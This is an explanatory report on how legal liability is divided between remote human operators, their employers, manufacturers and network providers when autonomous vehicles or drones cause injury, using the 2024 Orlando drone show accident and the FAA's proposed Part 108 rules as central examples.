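# Allocating legal liability between remote human operators and autonomous systems

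## Who can be held liable when a person oversees a machine from a distance

In remote oversight, a machine does most or all of a task by itself while a person elsewhere watches it, advises it or takes control. Robotaxi companies, drone operators and hospitals with surgical robots all use some version of this. When such a machine injures somebody, courts and regulators apply law that mostly predates these machines to divide responsibility between the remote person and the companies that employed that person, built the machine or carried the signal between the two.

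Suppose a driverless taxi stops because a parked lorry blocks its lane. The taxi sends a request to an operations centre in another city, where a worker looks at the camera feed and answers that the way is clear. The taxi pulls out and injures a cyclist. The cyclist could sue the worker, the worker's employer, the company that owns the fleet (which may have hired the employer as a contractor) or the vehicle's manufacturer. The cyclist could also sue the mobile network that carried the video or the supplier of the automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that performs the whole driving task within set conditions. The Law Commission's *Remote Driving* (2023), advice to the British government from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, lists much the same parties and adds a hacker.

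A self-driving taxi cannot itself be held liable, because American law does not let anyone sue a robot as though it were a person (Casey, 2019, *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*). When the motorcyclist Oscar Nilsson alleged in 2018 that a self-driving Cruise car had driven negligently, he sued General Motors, Cruise's parent company.

### The routes to liability

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take the care the law requires. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) divides it into duty, breach, causation and damage, all of which a claimant must prove. A duty of care is the legal obligation to take reasonable care towards particular people, and a motorist plainly owes one to a cyclist. Whether a worker who only answers a question owes the same duty is disputed, because robotaxi companies say such staff are not drivers. Breach means falling short of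 reasonable care. If the cyclist was clearly visible on the screen and the worker was reading a text message, breach is easy to show. If the lorry hid the cyclist from every camera, the court would have to consider whether a careful worker would have answered at all.

Causation has two parts. The injury must not have happened without the breach, and the link between them must be direct enough that the defendant could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The worker's lawyer could argue that the software put the taxi in front of the cyclist, because the ADS planned its own path after receiving the worker's answer. Against this, the self-driving safety specialist Phil Koopman argues in *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems* that there is no reason to request an answer if a different one could not change what the vehicle does. Damage is the simplest element in this case, since a broken leg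 clearly counts. Courts are less willing to compensate purely financial losses, such as a nearby shop's lost sales while police close the street.

Casey thinks lawyers exaggerate how much harder it is to prove carelessness by a company than by a person when the fault may lie somewhere in millions of lines of code. A court can infer fault from circumstantial evidence under an old rule called *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), and modern vehicles log their accidents in great detail, so nobody needs to find the faulty line. That depends on the right data surviving. The Law Commission noted in 2023 that the American standard for crash recorders covered only the five seconds before impact, while a US government study found that understanding 90% of accidents would require about twenty seconds. A remote worker's instruction could easily fall outside the five-second window.

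An injured person rarely seeks compensation from the worker, since few workers could pay for a serious injury. Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in their work. The cyclist must prove that the worker was negligent, was an employee and was acting within the scope of the job. The employer cannot defend itself by showing that it was careful. In Junko Yoshida's *Robotaxi's Million Dollar Question*, the interviewee, Gallun, says this doctrine would traditionally treat an employed teleoperator as a human driver. Statutes that name the ADS as the driver complicate this and leave the legal status of remote assistance unclear. An employer can also be negligent in its own right, for instance by giving one worker too many vehicles to handle. The cyclist can bring that claim without showing that the worker did anything wrong.

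Strict liability does not require proof of carelessness. Its general American form covers abnormally dangerous activities. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes these as unusual activities that carry a high risk of harm even when people take reasonable care. If the claimant proves that an activity belongs to that class and caused foreseeable harm, whoever carried it out must pay. A taxi ride does not fit this class well, because courts have long treated ordinary driving as a matter of negligence. But legislatures can impose strict liability directly. Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 requires the insurer to pay when an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault.

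Product liability falls on the manufacturer or seller of a defective product. The claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. The defect may lie in the design, the manufacture, or the instructions and warnings. A remote workstation that displayed an old image without marking it as old might be defective. Lawyers usually class product liability as strict liability, but Casey points out that a claimant who alleges a defective design must still show fault. According to Weil and colleagues, whether the software supplier also pays depends on its contract with the carmaker and on whether a court treats driving software as a product or a service.

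Road claims are expected to move from drivers towards manufacturers as automation spreads, which may not help injured people. *Remote Operators and Their Accountability* describes product cases as far more expensive and harder to win than negligence cases. It warns that a claimant could lose on both grounds if the company denies that its remote assistant had any safety role and the claimant's experts find no design flaw. British injury lawyers similarly told the Law Commission that suing a manufacturer over a small claim can cost more than the claimant stands to win.

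The network provider is probably the hardest defendant to hold liable. A respondent to the same inquiry observed that broadband slows as customers join, so unless the provider has promised priority to remote driving, a claimant may never be able to prove that the service was inadequate at the time. Drones depend even more heavily on their links. Gentry (2020), in *Drone Law for Defense Lawyers*, identifies both the control station and the communication links as points of failure that may matter in negligence and product claims. If the GPS signal is interrupted, the drone may hover, fly to a prearranged landing place or, at worst, crash.

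Regulators can act without waiting for an injured person to make a claim. They must show that a company broke a rule or a licence condition, and the company then pays a fine or loses its licence. Greenberg Traurig's *Self-Driving Vehicles Liability Assignment in Crashes and Violations* reports that a California law in effect since 1 July 2026 lets police issue a notice of noncompliance directly to the manufacturer or operator when a vehicle breaks a traffic rule with its automated driving system engaged.

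Although a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt, criminal law is the most likely to hold the remote worker personally liable, because no employer or insurer can serve a prison sentence for them. In Britain, the worker's criminal liability depends heavily on whether they were driving. The Law Commission listed 81 offences that may apply to a driver, some of which require no proof of a guilty mind. A worker who was negligent while assisting rather than driving faces far fewer, chiefly a rarely used workplace safety offence and gross negligence manslaughter, which requires a serious and obvious risk of death and conduct that is "truly exceptionally bad".

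### Comparative fault

Several of these claims can succeed at once, and comparative fault determines how the damages are divided. Suppose the cyclist's losses come to $100,000. A jury puts 10% of the fault on the cyclist for riding without lights, 20% on the worker, 40% on the employer for overloading the worker and 30% on the manufacturer for a camera with a blind spot. The cyclist's recovery is reduced by 10%, to $90,000. The employer owes $40,000 for its own fault plus the worker's $20,000 through vicarious liability, and the manufacturer owes $30,000.

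If the worker were instead an independent contractor with no insurance or savings, the cyclist might never collect the worker's $20,000 in American states where each defendant pays only its own share. In states that keep joint and several liability, the cyclist could collect the whole $90,000 from either company and leave that company to seek contributions from the others. (Some states also bar the claim if the claimant's own share of fault is at least half, and others only if it is more than half.) Assigning a share of fault to a remote worker can therefore reduce both the victim's compensation and the amount paid by the companies that designed the worker's job.

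### What remote staff see and do

How much fault a jury could fairly place on the worker depends on the worker's job. Koopman distinguishes six roles that people have around such machines, each with an on-site and a remote version: operator, supervisor, decider, responder, standby and maintainer. The debate over remote liability mostly concerns people who steer the machines, watch them or respond to them.

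In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls a vehicle's steering, braking or acceleration. The remote driver typically has live video on several screens and often a wheel and pedals. A surgeon who moves a robot's instruments from another hospital and a drone pilot who flies by hand have the same kind of continuous control. Gentry notes that the drone pilot's equipment may be anything from a phone to a ground station with several monitors, and remote crews have a poorer sense of what is happening around the aircraft.

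A remote supervisor watches one or more machines that run themselves and intervenes when needed. The supervisor's controls can range from a replica wheel and brake pedal to just a stop button. According to Koopman, the defining feature of the job is that the supervisor has to notice trouble even if the vehicle sends no request for help. The Law Commission would count anyone who monitors a vehicle with a view to immediate, safety-critical intervention as a driver, even if that person never touches a control.

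The taxi worker's job was remote assistance, in which a person gives the vehicle information or advice and the ADS carries out the manoeuvre. An assistant generally sees the vehicle's camera feeds once a request arrives and may know nothing about the minutes before it. KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes this work at Pony.ai, where operators never steer, brake or accelerate. An operator might call one passenger about an unfastened seat belt and another about forgotten earphones, and later deal with a car that has reached a temporary road closure where an officer is directing traffic.

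Some companies assign particular vehicles to each remote assistant, while others put requests in a queue. In *A Multi-Domain Review of Challenges and Lessons Learned for Scaling AV Operations*, written for the non-profit research organisation MITRE, Rudin, Lettie and colleagues (2025) advise companies to treat remote assistance as safety-critical until there is enough evidence that it introduces no safety risk. After a collision, a remote responder may have to work out whether somebody is trapped under the vehicle, relying on damaged sensors and without a script to follow.

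These differences affect whether there was a breach. A supervisor who fails to spot a cyclist approaching from the side has failed at their main task, whereas an assistant who had to identify an object in the road may never have had the side camera open. But the roles are hard to separate clearly. The software company Oxbotica told the Law Commission that in many modern cars even the person at the wheel is only advising electronic systems, and the transport consultancy TRL observed that "advising" an emergency stop looks very much like braking. The Commission left the courts to draw the line as a matter of fact and degree. English courts have sometimes counted very limited control as driving: one convicted a drunk man who released a parking brake and let the car roll 30 feet with the steering locked.

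### Meaningful and nominal oversight

Oversight is meaningful when the person has the information, time, skill and controls to prevent the harm, whatever their job title. A person who is formally responsible but lacks one or more of these has only nominal oversight.

A remote operator needs information, time, skill and controls to prevent an accident, and lacking any one of them can make the others useless. The screen must show the hazard soon enough for the operator to respond. Latency is the delay between an event at the machine and its appearance to the operator, or between a command and its effect. With a half-second delay, a cyclist riding at 20 km/h is nearly three metres from the position shown on the screen. The operator also needs time to look, understand and act, and has less of it as the number of machines per worker grows. Skill requires practice as well as training, since people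 lose abilities when automation does the work for them. The controls must also suit the danger. A worker who can only answer yes or no, for example, cannot stop a taxi once it has moved off.

Existing liability rules do not always meet the four tests. For careless driving, English courts hold a learner to the standard of an experienced driver, so lack of skill is no excuse. Using a car with bald tyres is an offence even if the driver did not know about them, which is harsh on a remote driver who has never stood next to the car. The Law Commission therefore proposed a defence that compares the accused with a competent and careful remote driver who has the same signal and workstation, however poor. The court would then consider the information and controls the driver had, but the defence would not protect a driver who ignored a clear alert on the screen.

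### The moral crumple zone

Koopman warns that a company can put a person in a position where a mistake is inevitable, and that making a scapegoat of that person would be unjust. The best-known name for this danger is the "moral crumple zone", from *Moral Crumple Zones* by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a human operator who had limited control over the system absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

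Her main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to fix a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. Backup water could not get through because someone had left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, and the control room had no indicator of their position. The operators also had no direct reading of the cooling water in the steam generator. They inferred the level from another tank, which stayed full. They thought there was too much water, so they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted.

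Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission later described systemic problems at the plant, but it also concluded that the accident would have been minor without human failures. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but objects that the story left out the people who designed the control room, the managers who had tolerated the clogging for weeks and the regulators who ignored the problem. Judged by the four tests, the operators had powerful controls but lacked the information to use them safely, which may be worse than having no controls.

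She finds a similar pattern in the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the unprepared crew took over and stalled the aircraft. The autopilot had performed as its certification required, but no certificate covered the handover to the crew, so only the pilots could officially have failed.

Elish chose her two accidents because they illustrate the moral crumple zone, so they cannot show how common it is, and she does not claim that every automated system produces one. She gives the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, as a counterexample. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the malfunction, and investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer by the time the story became public. Elish also writes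 about public blame, particularly in the United States, rather than legal liability, although she suspects that public blame influences liability through news coverage and official accident reports.

The person blamed for a crash may not be the one who pays the damages. Newspapers might blame the remote taxi operator for a cyclist's injuries, while the employer's insurer pays the cyclist in full. An operator who is charged with a crime, however, bears the consequences personally.

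## Orlando, 2024: one remote pilot responsible for 500 drones

Federal investigators traced a drone accident in Orlando, Florida, to one remote pilot's mistake, while the injured boy's mother sued the city and four companies. On 21 December 2024, Sky Elements, a Texas company, flew 500 drones in a holiday light show for the city at Lake Eola, a downtown park. Thousands of people came to watch (ABC News, *FAA probes holiday drone show accident that injured a boy in Florida*). The city's contract required the drones to fly over the lake and stay clear of the crowd (FOX 35 Orlando, *New details emerge about Lake Eola drone show mishap*).

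The company behind a show like this prepares an animation in advance, and software turns it into a separate flight path for each drone. The pilot loads the paths, starts the show and monitors it from a ground control station, but nobody steers the drones. Each drone at Lake Eola weighed about a kilogram and had four propellers.

### From setup to collision

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, released its first findings in January 2025. According to its *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*, the pilot described a standard setup on a small peninsula in the lake, including preflight checks, laying out the grid of drones on the ground and making sure the programming matched on all the show computers.

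Two of the settings were wrong. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), a news story on the board's later report, the centre of the show in the software was about 5 metres from its intended location, and its heading was about seven degrees out. The misalignment moved the flight area about 18 metres closer to the spectators. An error of seven degrees is hard to notice on a launch grid, but it moves a point 150 metres away by about that distance. The pilot could have found both errors by comparing the settings on his screen with the ground in front of him, and could then have corrected them or cancelled the show without endangering anyone. Checking that the computers matched would not have revealed the errors if they all had the same wrong settings.

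The geofence, a virtual fence that limits where a drone may fly, was also set wrong. Twelve days before the show, Sky Elements had reduced the geofence's buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre, but the pilot had not updated his laptop. Investigators found that the larger buffer shrank the safety area, presumably because it gave the drones extra room to stray outside their planned airspace and so put the fence nearer the crowd. The rotated heading brought the fence nearer still. The pilot could have caught this error before takeoff too, if he had remembered the new standard and opened the setting.

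Shortly before the show, about five drones failed to accept their launch data. The pilot could see the problem and dealt with it. Work on the Wi-Fi brought all 500 drones onto the network about five minutes before showtime. After a soft reboot of the whole fleet, all but two drones showed green, and the crew removed those two.

However, the drones had not received the launch parameter file, which contained their final flight paths, and the centre was still misaligned. The green display evidently did not depend on either problem, and the pilot armed the drones and began the countdown. He could still have called off the show, but nothing on the screen indicated that he should. The late troubleshooting may have distracted him from sending the file. Sky Elements later proposed more time on site "to reduce time pressures", which suggests that the company thought haste had played some part.

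Investigators also found that when somebody adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change. The crew removed two drones, which also left 498. If those were the two that missed the update, this error probably caused no collisions.

Drones in a show rise in layers, and the first visible sign of trouble was that these layers rose unevenly at liftoff. Because the centre was wrong, the software had assigned drones to the wrong flight paths, and several crossed one another during takeoff. The drones lit up, moved towards the first image of the animation and began to collide. Many fell, and one flew towards the audience and struck a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest. He had open-heart surgery the next day, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida mom of boy hurt in Lake Eola drone show mishap*.

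By then the pilot could do very little for the boy. Pausing the show took several steps, and nothing in the NTSB's account suggests he could have singled out the stray drone and stopped it in time. After the collisions, he watched the other drones directly and through the telemetry they sent to the ground station. He decided that continuing the show was safer for the audience than pausing it and recovering the drones from mid-air. The remaining drones finished the show and landed without further trouble.

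An earlier accident in Melbourne suggests that this decision was reasonable. On 14 July 2023, another pilot launched 500 drones over Victoria Harbour in wind above their published limit, according to *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) by the ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator. The pilot saw drones out of position and errors on the screen, but the swarm automatically continued towards the show area. As drones began to collide, the pilot ordered the swarm to hold its position and tried to bring back the worst affected individually. The ground station then lost contact with almost 400 drones, most of which came down in the harbour. The operator lost 427 in all. A pause might have worked in Orlando, where the equipment and the cause were different, but a pilot who has just watched drones collide can't assume that stopping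 the others in mid-air is safe.

### What Part 107 requires of the pilot

Part 107 of the federal aviation regulations has governed most commercial flights by small drones in the United States since 2016. Section 107.12 requires the person at the controls either to hold a remote pilot certificate or to fly under the direct supervision of a remote pilot in command who can immediately take direct control.

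Section 107.19 makes the remote pilot in command "directly responsible" for the operation and gives that person final authority over it. The pilot must ensure that the drone will pose no undue hazard to other people if it goes out of control for any reason, and must be able to direct the drone to comply with the rules. Section 107.49 requires the pilot, before takeoff, to assess the weather, the airspace and the location of people nearby, brief everyone taking part, and confirm that the control links work and the drone has enough power.

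These rules were written for a single aircraft. Section 107.35 forbids anyone from acting as remote pilot in command of more than one drone at a time. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which writes and enforces the rules, can waive this limit if it finds that the applicant can fly safely under the waiver's conditions. Drone shows need such a waiver, and Sky Elements was flying under one. The FAA stressed this requirement after the accident, according to Tampa Free Press' *Drone Disaster*.

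The FAA may waive only the rules listed in section 107.205, which include the one-aircraft limit but not the pilot's direct responsibility under section 107.19. The waiver therefore let Sky Elements fly 500 drones at once but left one person directly responsible for all of them.

### Whether one person can carry that responsibility

Before takeoff, one person can plausibly fulfil a remote pilot's duties for 500 drones. All the drones depended on the same centre point and heading, so the pilot did not have to work out 500 positions by hand. Preparation can also fulfil much of the duty to protect people from a loss of control. If the flight area and the geofence are far enough out over the water, a drone that fails will probably fall into the lake.

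When drones share settings, one wrong number can misdirect the whole fleet, and people are bad at spotting their own mistakes. A second person with a map and a compass might have caught both errors in a few minutes. Part 107 does not require a second person, and the checklist in section 107.49 does not mention a show's centre, its heading or its flight-path file. The NTSB found that Sky Elements had no formal process for independently verifying critical settings before launch.

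Once the drones are in the air, the pilot cannot monitor each one closely, because looking at all 500 for one second each would take more than eight minutes. A pilot can watch the overall shape of the swarm, read a summary on a screen and send commands to the fleet or to a few drones. That may be enough to notice that a show is going wrong, but it falls far short of directing 500 aircraft in the way section 107.19 seems to require. Section 107.12 requires a supervising pilot to be able to take direct control immediately, which no single pilot could do for several hundred drones.

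Pilot skill was also a problem in Melbourne, where the ground station's screen showed the wind speed throughout but the pilot did not know it was there. The software could not warn a pilot when the wind passed the limit, and the operator had no system for ensuring that its pilots could use all of the software's features. An operator that never teaches its pilots where to look has done little to give them the information, even if a court could describe the Melbourne pilot as having had it and failed to use it.

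Under the four tests of meaningful oversight, the Orlando pilot had adequate controls while the drones were on the ground, because he could cancel the show. He could also have obtained the information he needed, but he was short of time. Once the drones were in the air, he lacked both time and suitable controls. He is an imperfect example of Elish's moral crumple zone because he made a serious error when he could still have prevented the accident. However, his employer had set up the job so that nobody else would catch the error.

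### The penalties and the lawsuit

The FAA acted first against the company, suspending the Part 107 waiver that had let Sky Elements fly shows at night near crowds. At least five major shows across the country were called off as a result, according to DroneXL. For a company that sells drone shows, the suspension is probably a stronger incentive than a fine, which is capped at $75,000 per violation for unsafe drone flying.

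The FAA also suspended the pilot's certificate. In February 2026 it announced that it had taken action in 2025 against the certificates of eight remote pilots, including a suspension for "multiple safety violations" at Lake Eola (FAA, 2026). It did not say how long the suspension lasted. None of the four fines in the same announcement concerned the Orlando show.

The NTSB's conclusions were reported in September 2026. The board determined that the probable cause was the remote pilot in command's failure to position the show's centre correctly over the drones' location on the ground. It also criticised the lack of a cross-check, which let the wrong centre, the wrong heading, the uneven updates and the outdated geofence setting go unnoticed. The preliminary report had drawn attention to the missing launch file, but the probable cause concerned only the centre point. A reader who sees only the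 probable cause will learn about the pilot's error but not about the missing cross-check that left it undetected until launch.

The probable cause does not settle who must pay. Federal law bars parties from using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, although they can generally use the facts its investigators collect. A jury would have to judge the pilot's mistake and the company's procedures for itself.

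Sky Elements told investigators that it now gives crews more time on site, requires the chief pilot or a second-in-command to verify the setup before every show, and gives remote pilots more training. The Melbourne operator went further and now requires two approved pilots at every show, along with test flights by single drones to measure the wind. A second check makes it more likely that somebody will catch a wrong number. But none of Sky Elements' changes affects the ground station, so a future pilot could still see a green status for every drone when the flight paths are missing. By contrast, Damoda, which made the Melbourne drones, was considering an update that would alert pilots to excessive wind.

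The boy's mother, Adriana Edgerton, sued on 8 August 2025 in the state circuit court in Orange County. She alleges negligence and product liability against the City of Orlando and four companies, according to DroneDJ's *Mother sues Orlando after holiday drone show injures child* (2025). News 6 (2025) reported that the defendants include Sky Elements and the manufacturer Uvify, and FOX 35 Orlando reported that another is a Latvian software firm. The pilot is not a defendant. No judgment or settlement has been reported.

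The negligence claim against Sky Elements could rest on the pilot's carelessness, if he was an employee, or on the company's own failure to arrange a second check. The product claim is harder to predict. Edgerton's lawyers could argue that each drone measures its own position, so the software could have compared those positions with the centre point and refused to launch when they didn't match. The manufacturers could reply that the system followed the pilot's instructions, and that a professional operator should check its own settings.

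In Florida, defendants generally pay only their own share of the damages, and since the state supreme court's decision in *Fabre v. Marin* (1993), juries have been able to assign fault to people nobody has sued. If the pilot was an independent contractor, the boy might therefore never receive the pilot's share. At the time of the accident, Florida law also capped what one person could collect from a local government, such as the city, at $200,000 unless the legislature approved more.

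### Pilots who flew by hand

Authorities have punished other drone pilots more harshly, but those pilots chose where to fly and guided the drone there themselves.

The first well-known case was against Raphael Pirker, who filmed the University of Virginia from a small powered glider in 2011. The FAA alleged that he had flown close to a heliport and straight at a person on the pavement, who had to get out of the way. Nobody was hurt, but the FAA sought $10,000 for careless or reckless operation. An administrative judge dismissed the case because he did not think the rule covered model aircraft. The NTSB, which also hears appeals against FAA penalties, reversed him in *Huerta v. Pirker* (2014) and held that a drone is an aircraft. Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting fault. The decision established that the FAA could punish careless drone flying even before Part 107 existed.

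In June 2015 Paul Skinner injured two people with a drone he was flying along a Seattle street crowded for the Pride parade. The drone hit an office tower and fell, striking a man on the head and then a woman, who suffered a cut forehead and concussion. A jury convicted Skinner of reckless endangerment in January 2017, and according to Air & Space's *If You Crash a Drone, You Might Land Yourself in Jail* he was the first drone pilot convicted of a crime for the way he flew. The judge sentenced him to a year in jail and a $5,000 fine, then suspended all but 30 days and $500. His lawyers were preparing an appeal.

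The prosecution had to prove that Skinner knew the flight was risky and went ahead anyway. It relied on his membership of a model aircraft association and on safety warnings in documents, including his own application for permission to fly commercially. His lawyer argued that nobody had shown Skinner had read them. Similar evidence against the Orlando pilot would be hard to find. He held a certificate and flew with federal permission, and nothing public suggests that he knew the centre point was wrong when he started the countdown.

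Peter Akemann flew his drone towards the Palisades wildfire near Los Angeles in January 2025. It hit a firefighting aircraft and left a football-sized hole in the wing, which grounded the aircraft for several days, according to the summary of the charge on Rupprecht Law, the site of the aviation lawyer Jonathan Rupprecht. Akemann pleaded guilty to unsafe operation of a drone. *Drone Lawsuits in 2026* (Dockrell, 2026) reports that a court sentenced him in September 2025 to 14 days in prison, 30 days of home confinement and two years of supervised release. He also had to pay $146,765 in restitution. Akemann received a prison sentence even though he hurt nobody. The known official penalty for the Orlando pilot, whose show put a child in intensive care, is a suspended certificate. The difference makes sense if criminal law is meant to punish dangerous choices rather than mistakes in setting up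 a machine.

The FAA has since become stricter with both kinds of pilot. Dockrell, who runs a drone company, explains that the agency often used to begin with a conversation about compliance. Since early 2026, it has taken legal action by default when a drone flight endangers the public. That may encourage pilots to check their settings more carefully, but it doesn't give them a colleague to double-check them. The FAA's proposed Part 108 would make a company responsible instead of the individual pilot.

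There is almost no reported civil case law on injuries caused by drones flying automatically. The federal cases on Rupprecht's long list of drone litigation are mostly prosecutions, patent disputes and challenges to regulations. In one of the few that began with an injury, a photography company's drone hit a wedding guest, who lost the sight in one eye. But that lawsuit was between the company and its insurer, and the court decided only that the policy's aircraft exclusion applied to drones. Edgerton's case could produce one of the first rulings on how to divide fault among a pilot, an operator and the makers of an automated fleet. If the parties settle, as most do in injury cases, there will be no ruling for later courts to follow.

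## The proposed US rule that replaces the drone pilot with a company

On 7 August 2025 the FAA proposed a set of rules, Part 108, for routine drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), in which nobody on the crew can see the aircraft directly. The existing rules, Part 107, allow such flights only under a waiver. Pilot Institute, which trains drone pilots, gives the example of a pipeline company managing 20 separate waivers to keep its inspections going. Part 108 would give companies a standing approval instead. It would also replace the remote pilot in command with two kinds of staff, neither of whom would need a pilot's certificate. The FAA had not issued a final version by 3 December 2026.

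The Orlando show would probably have stayed under Part 107, because its pilot could see the drones and the proposed Part 108 does not allow flights over crowded parks. But Part 108 addresses the same problem of one person overseeing more aircraft than they could fly themselves.

### Permits and certificates

A company could apply for either of two approvals, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. A permit would cover lower-risk work, with limits on fleet size and drone weight, and the FAA could issue it quickly. An operating certificate would cover larger fleets and heavier or faster drones, but would require a more thorough review and closer supervision. In both cases, the FAA would have to approve the area where the company flies, and the company would need adequate communications coverage there and a procedure for when it loses contact with a drone.

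A delivery company with a permit could have up to 100 drones of up to 55 pounds (25 kg) each, according to Pilot Institute, and a surveying company could have 25 heavier ones. Permit holders would have to avoid the most populated areas. The FAA would sort areas into five categories of population density, using LandScan USA, a national population dataset (Nilsson, 2025, in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*). Flying within half a mile of a group of 100 or more people would require a certificate, so most deliveries over city streets probably would too.

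Certificate holders would also need a safety management system, a formal process for identifying hazards, reducing them and checking that the precautions work. With such a system, Sky Elements might have noticed that nobody was double-checking its pilots' settings. Permit holders would need trained staff and an operations manual but not a safety management system, even with 100 drones.

### The supervisor and the coordinator

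Every company flying under Part 108 would appoint an operations supervisor, who would ensure that flights comply with the rules and that staff know their jobs. Pilot Institute quotes the FAA's description of this person as "directly responsible for and the final authority as to" the safe operation of all the company's drones. Section 107.19 uses nearly the same wording for the pilot of a single aircraft. So the proposal moves responsibility to the company but still singles out one person within it, who may not be watching any drone when one crashes.

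Flight coordinators would oversee the drones in the air and intervene if necessary. A new coordinator would need at least five hours' experience with the drone's make and model, supervised by a qualified colleague, and then five hours every year to stay current. This is less of a step down from Part 107 than it sounds, because the Part 107 certificate requires a written test but no flight test. A newly certificated pilot may never have flown the drone in question. The larger change is that the employer, rather than the FAA, would decide whether the coordinator was qualified.

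The coordinator would issue high-level commands through automated systems rather than fly the drone by hand, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The FAA calls this simplified user interaction. A coordinator might command a drone to return or land, and the software would carry out the maneuver. The drone would have to keep itself stable in bad weather or after an equipment failure, and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. The FAA reasons that as drones become more autonomous, "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease."

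The proposal sets no fixed number of drones per coordinator, and its limit of 100 delivery drones applies to the company's fleet. Section 108.210(b) would forbid a company to assign a coordinator more drones than that person can safely manage, in emergencies as well as normal conditions. A coordinator might comfortably watch 20 drones on a calm day, but all 20 could need attention when a storm arrives. The manufacturer's manual would have to state a ratio of drones to coordinators, and the FAA would judge plans to fly several drones at once case by case. Manufacturers have a commercial reason to publish a high ratio, since it lets their customers employ fewer people.

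Long working hours could undermine even a cautious ratio of drones to staff, because it is hard to stay alert while watching screens on which, most days, nothing goes wrong. The proposed rule would allow staff to be on duty for 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' continuous rest in every 24.

### A delivery drone that loses its route

Suppose a hospital uses a drone to carry its own medicines between two clinics. (The FAA cannot waive Part 107's line-of-sight rule for a business paid to carry other people's goods, so commercial parcel carriers need a different approval.) A software fault erases the planned route while the drone is over a street, and the drone drifts, comes down and breaks a pedestrian's arm.

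Under Part 107, the FAA would first ask whether the remote pilot in command had made the required checks and could still direct the drone. If the pilot had manual controls and a working link but failed to use them, the FAA could suspend the pilot's certificate. It could also withdraw the hospital's waiver, as it did with Sky Elements' waiver.

Under Part 108, a coordinator would see a warning and order the drone to land. If the drone ignored the order, the coordinator could perhaps try another command but could not steer it away from the pedestrian. The FAA would turn to the hospital, which holds the approval, and to its operations supervisor. Investigators might ask whether the hospital had checked communications coverage along the street, trained the coordinator and kept the number of drones manageable. The hospital would have to keep records of the flight path and the staff assigned to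 the flight, and report a malfunction that took the drone into an unauthorised area.

The FAA could also pursue the manufacturer, which would have declared that the design met accepted standards and would have to keep flight data for at least two years. If an outside company had supplied faulty traffic data, it might be answerable under Part 146, a companion set of rules. The coordinator would have no pilot's certificate to lose, but the hospital could still dismiss them.

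Who compensates the pedestrian remains mostly a question of state tort law. The pedestrian could sue the hospital for an employee's negligence under either set of rules. If the employee was a pilot with manual controls, the pedestrian's lawyer could argue that a careful person would have steered away. That argument fails if the employee was a coordinator who promptly gave the only useful command available. The pedestrian would then have to prove that the hospital itself was careless or bring a costlier product claim. Part 108 could therefore make the company more clearly answerable to the FAA while making a small injury claim harder to win.

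The new duties could also help the pedestrian. In many states, breaking a safety regulation counts as evidence of negligence or as negligence itself. If the manufacturer's manual allowed ten drones per coordinator and the hospital assigned 20, the breach would be easy to show. The pedestrian would still have to prove that the overload caused the injury, which is doubtful if the drone would not have responded to any command. A hospital that kept to the ratio would cite its compliance in its defence, although complying with a regulation does not usually prove reasonable care.

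### Whether to keep the pilot

Supporters of the proposal want the organisation that chooses the drones, writes the procedures and decides how many people to employ to be responsible. *Beyond Line of Sight*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this better reflects how companies run their drone programmes. Britain has taken a similar approach to driverless vehicles. The Orlando accident supports the argument, since the pilot's certificate did not prevent his mistake and only his employer could have required a second check.

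Another argument is economic. Commercial UAV News calls the model of one pilot per drone a bottleneck for large delivery networks and long inspections. The American manufacturer Skydio says its software changes the job from "hands-on flight control" to "orchestration" (Skydio's *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*), though it is promoting its own product. Huber (2025) reports in *Part 108* that Zipline, which delivers medical supplies and food, has logged over 115 million autonomous miles. That is good evidence that routine deliveries do not need manual control, but the mileage total does not show how often a pilot could have prevented an accident.

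The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, told the FAA that the proposal merely formalises flights that companies already make under waivers. This is a reasonable argument for allowing more BVLOS flights, but a weaker one for removing the pilot, because flights under Part 107 waivers have a certificated remote pilot in command.

DroneUp, a drone delivery company, supports most of the framework but "unequivocally opposes" removing the remote pilot. It considers "flight coordinator" an ambiguous title that lacks the rigour of established aviation jobs such as chief pilot. At a minimum, it wants the FAA to rename the position and base its training on the requirements for specialists who support helicopter air ambulance flights from the ground. DroneUp would have to pay for that training itself, so its objection is harder to dismiss as self-interest. Duquette, in *Clear Words, Safer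 Skies*, draws on her experience as a licensed aircraft dispatcher to call for stricter accountability for anyone who makes operational decisions.

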